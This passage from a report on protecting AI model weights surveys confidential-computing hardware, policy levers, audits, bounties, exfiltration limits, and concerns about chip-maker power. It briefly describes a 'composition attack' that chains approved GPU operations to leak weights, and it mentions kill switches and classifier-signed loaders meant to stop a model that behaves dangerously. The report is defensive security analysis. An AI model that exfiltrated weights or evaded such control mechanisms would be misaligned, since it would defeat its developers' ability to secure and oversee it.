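### Ways to speed up development

The delays in this table are estimates based on the assumptions that a new chip feature takes about four years, as NVIDIA's first confidential GPU did, and that software and rules can change sooner.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Likely delay |
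|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | Chip makers see too little demand | About four years |
| Government procurement and standards | Buyers have no common definition of a protected accelerator | One to two years for existing chips, five or more for new features |
| Research grants | Nobody has a cheap, proven way to resist physical attacks | Five years or more |
| Open chip designs | Each maker builds its own root of trust, often in secret | Two to four years |
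| Shared link standards | Products from different makers cannot protect data together | Months if the hardware exists, otherwise years |
| Independent audits | Outsiders cannot check closed firmware | Months, or years if the flaw is in the silicon |
| Prizes | Too few skilled people report flaws | The same |

Large buyers have the most direct influence, since NVIDIA started its research because one customer asked for it. Anthropic has agreed to buy multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to CIO Dive. Google has probably finished designing the first of those chips, but a customer this large could make security features a condition of later orders.

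Thiergart and colleagues recommend writing such features into contracts before tapeout, when the maker sends a finished design to the factory. The buyer should then test a sample of the chips to confirm that the host cannot read their memory and that they reject unsigned firmware. A maker that started from nothing at the end of 2026 and took four years would deliver its first chips around the end of 2030, too late for the task force's target. A developer that designs its own chip can set the requirements itself. OpenAI has done so with Broadcom on a chip called Jalapeño, which it plans to start deploying by the end of 2026.

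Governments could make demand more uniform. The US standards agency NIST last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before the first confidential GPU shipped, and the guidance covers only CPUs. elsiejang1 proposes extending it to accelerators, model weights and key management. This would cost little compared with designing a chip. The US government's programme to promote exports of complete AI systems, from chips to models, requires security measures but lacks specific guidance for hardware. A rule requiring confidential mode on exported systems with valuable weights could apply to existing NVIDIA chips.

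Public research money could pay for protections that the market undersupplies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that AI companies bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind if they spend more on security than their rivals. He proposes that the US National Science Foundation and DARPA fund tamper-resistant hardware and confidential computing until prototypes work in realistic conditions. He also wants the government to license its own anti-tamper technology to companies and build sites for testing attacks on AI hardware. His largest proposal, for full-scale data centres at Security Level 5, would cost tens of billions of dollars.

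These proposals are unfunded. OpenAI has invited applications for work on secure infrastructure through its cybersecurity grant programme, which began in 2023 with only $1 million. That could support a few researchers, but a modern test chip would cost far more.

Open designs save small chip companies some work. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, in 2022. Any chipmaker can include it, and outsiders can inspect its logic, although they cannot easily confirm that a manufactured chip matches the design exactly. Caliptra handles a chip's identity, start-up checks and attestation, but the chipmaker still has to add the memory firewall and encrypted links.

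The quickest gains on link standards would probably come from software. Companies that want faster confidential GPUs could pay engineers to finish support for TDISP and IDE in Linux and in drivers. This would not require a new chip, and it would help both customers who want privacy and owners of model weights.

Audits are also cheap compared with AI hardware. A review as long as NCC Group's 100-day audit of Private AI Compute would cost $250,000 at an assumed rate of $2,500 a day. The most useful audits now would cover NVIDIA's closed CUDA driver and Blackwell's NVLink encryption. NVIDIA would have to give the auditors access to both.

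Apple uses both outside audits and prizes to test the security of Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company gave auditors and selected researchers early access to its testing tools, then released the tools to everyone. Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million and plans to give researchers access to live servers in Google's cloud. The rewards have to be large because attackers also pay well for flaws. RAND cites prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million for a single unknown software flaw.

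A developer could run a similar contest for weights without risking a valuable model. It could load random numbers onto a confidential server, give contestants the whole machine, and pay anyone who extracts the numbers. This would test the server against the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their threat models.

### Research problems that remain

The most valuable change would be to remove the CPU from the set of parts that can read the weights, so that an attack on the CPU could no longer expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can use the key:

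1. The accelerator creates a key pair and signs an attestation report that contains the public key.
2. The key broker checks the report and encrypts the weights' key with that public key.
3. The CPU passes the encrypted key and weights to the accelerator without being able to read them.
4. The accelerator decrypts the weights inside its own package.

A device attached to the server's memory bus would then record only ciphertext. The accelerator would need a reliable way to check the programs the CPU sends it, since it could no longer trust the CPU to choose them.

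Checking each program's signature doesn't stop an attacker from combining approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of memory, and another might send a block to the user as the model's answer. Both are harmless in normal use, but together they could send out the weights piece by piece. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and report that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

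One possible approach is that of Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that keeps the CPU outside the trusted boundary and has the accelerator's firmware check each task and the sequence of tasks. Alternatively, engineers could merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This would not need the chip maker's help, but every change to the model's software would take more work.

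Protecting against physical tampering is harder, because the protection has to cover a hot, high-power chip that technicians need to cool and replace. Memory encryption that has lower overhead and also hides repeated values would help both GPUs and server CPUs.

RAND recommends an AI equivalent of the hardware security modules that banks use to sign or decrypt data without releasing the key. The device would accept a prompt and return an answer, but would have no command that could export the weights. It would be less flexible than a GPU, so it might suit a finished model better than one that researchers are still changing.

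### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

The main cost of confidential mode to a developer may come from lost speed. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and the slowdown adds 5% to the bill, the extra $500 million could instead employ 2,000 security staff at $250,000 each. They could guard buildings, review code and reduce the number of people with access to the weights, which would also help protect research ideas and unencrypted backups.

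RAND's advice partly supports this objection. RAND generally recommends completing the measures for one level before spending heavily on the next, and warns that extra investment against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A company whose engineers can copy weights to a laptop should fix that before paying for confidential GPUs.

However, well-configured servers lose only about 3% of their speed on some workloads, and a developer can reserve confidential mode for its most valuable models. Guards also help less in a rented data centre, where the cloud company hires them. RAND exempts measures with long lead times from its order of priorities. A developer can tighten access rules within months, but one that asks for a new chip feature only when it needs it may wait four years.

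Limits on outgoing data are perhaps the strongest alternative. RAND's example for SL4 is a yearly limit of 5% of the weights' size. For a model with a trillion 8-bit weights, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB per second. At four bytes per token, the model could send out roughly 400 tokens per second. One of Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU servers produced about 2,500 tokens per second. Such a limit could work well for a model used internally by a few researchers, but a public service would exceed it with a single busy server. Public services therefore have more to gain from confidential computing.

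### Power over chips and their owners

Another objection is that attestation makes everyone depend on a few chip makers. If a developer accepts only certified GPUs, NVIDIA gains influence over which machines can run the developer's models, and a new chip maker may struggle to get onto the approved list. NVIDIA could also revoke a certificate by mistake or under government pressure.

Independent checks can reduce this power. Apple uses two roots of trust, so no single vendor can vouch for a machine alone, and InfoQ reports that the certificate company DigiCert provides attestation separate from Google's. These checks don't protect against a hidden flaw in the GPU itself, but open designs and access for auditors would make one easier to find.

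The same features could restrict what people do with hardware they own. Anthropic has suggested that its loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests, before running a model. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, wants real-time kill switches in AI clusters as well as secure execution paths in chips. Supporters see these controls as ways to stop misuse or a model that behaves dangerously. But a hardware maker or government could also use them to block lawful research, disable a rival's machines or force owners to buy approved software.

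Confidential computing can protect a model without giving anyone else control over the owner's chip. An owner who switches off confidential mode on an NVIDIA GPU loses access to the protected model but can still run other software. A chip that ran only approved programs in every mode, or that its maker could disable remotely, would restrict its owner much more. Governments that fund or require confidential computing features could insist that owners remain able to switch them off.
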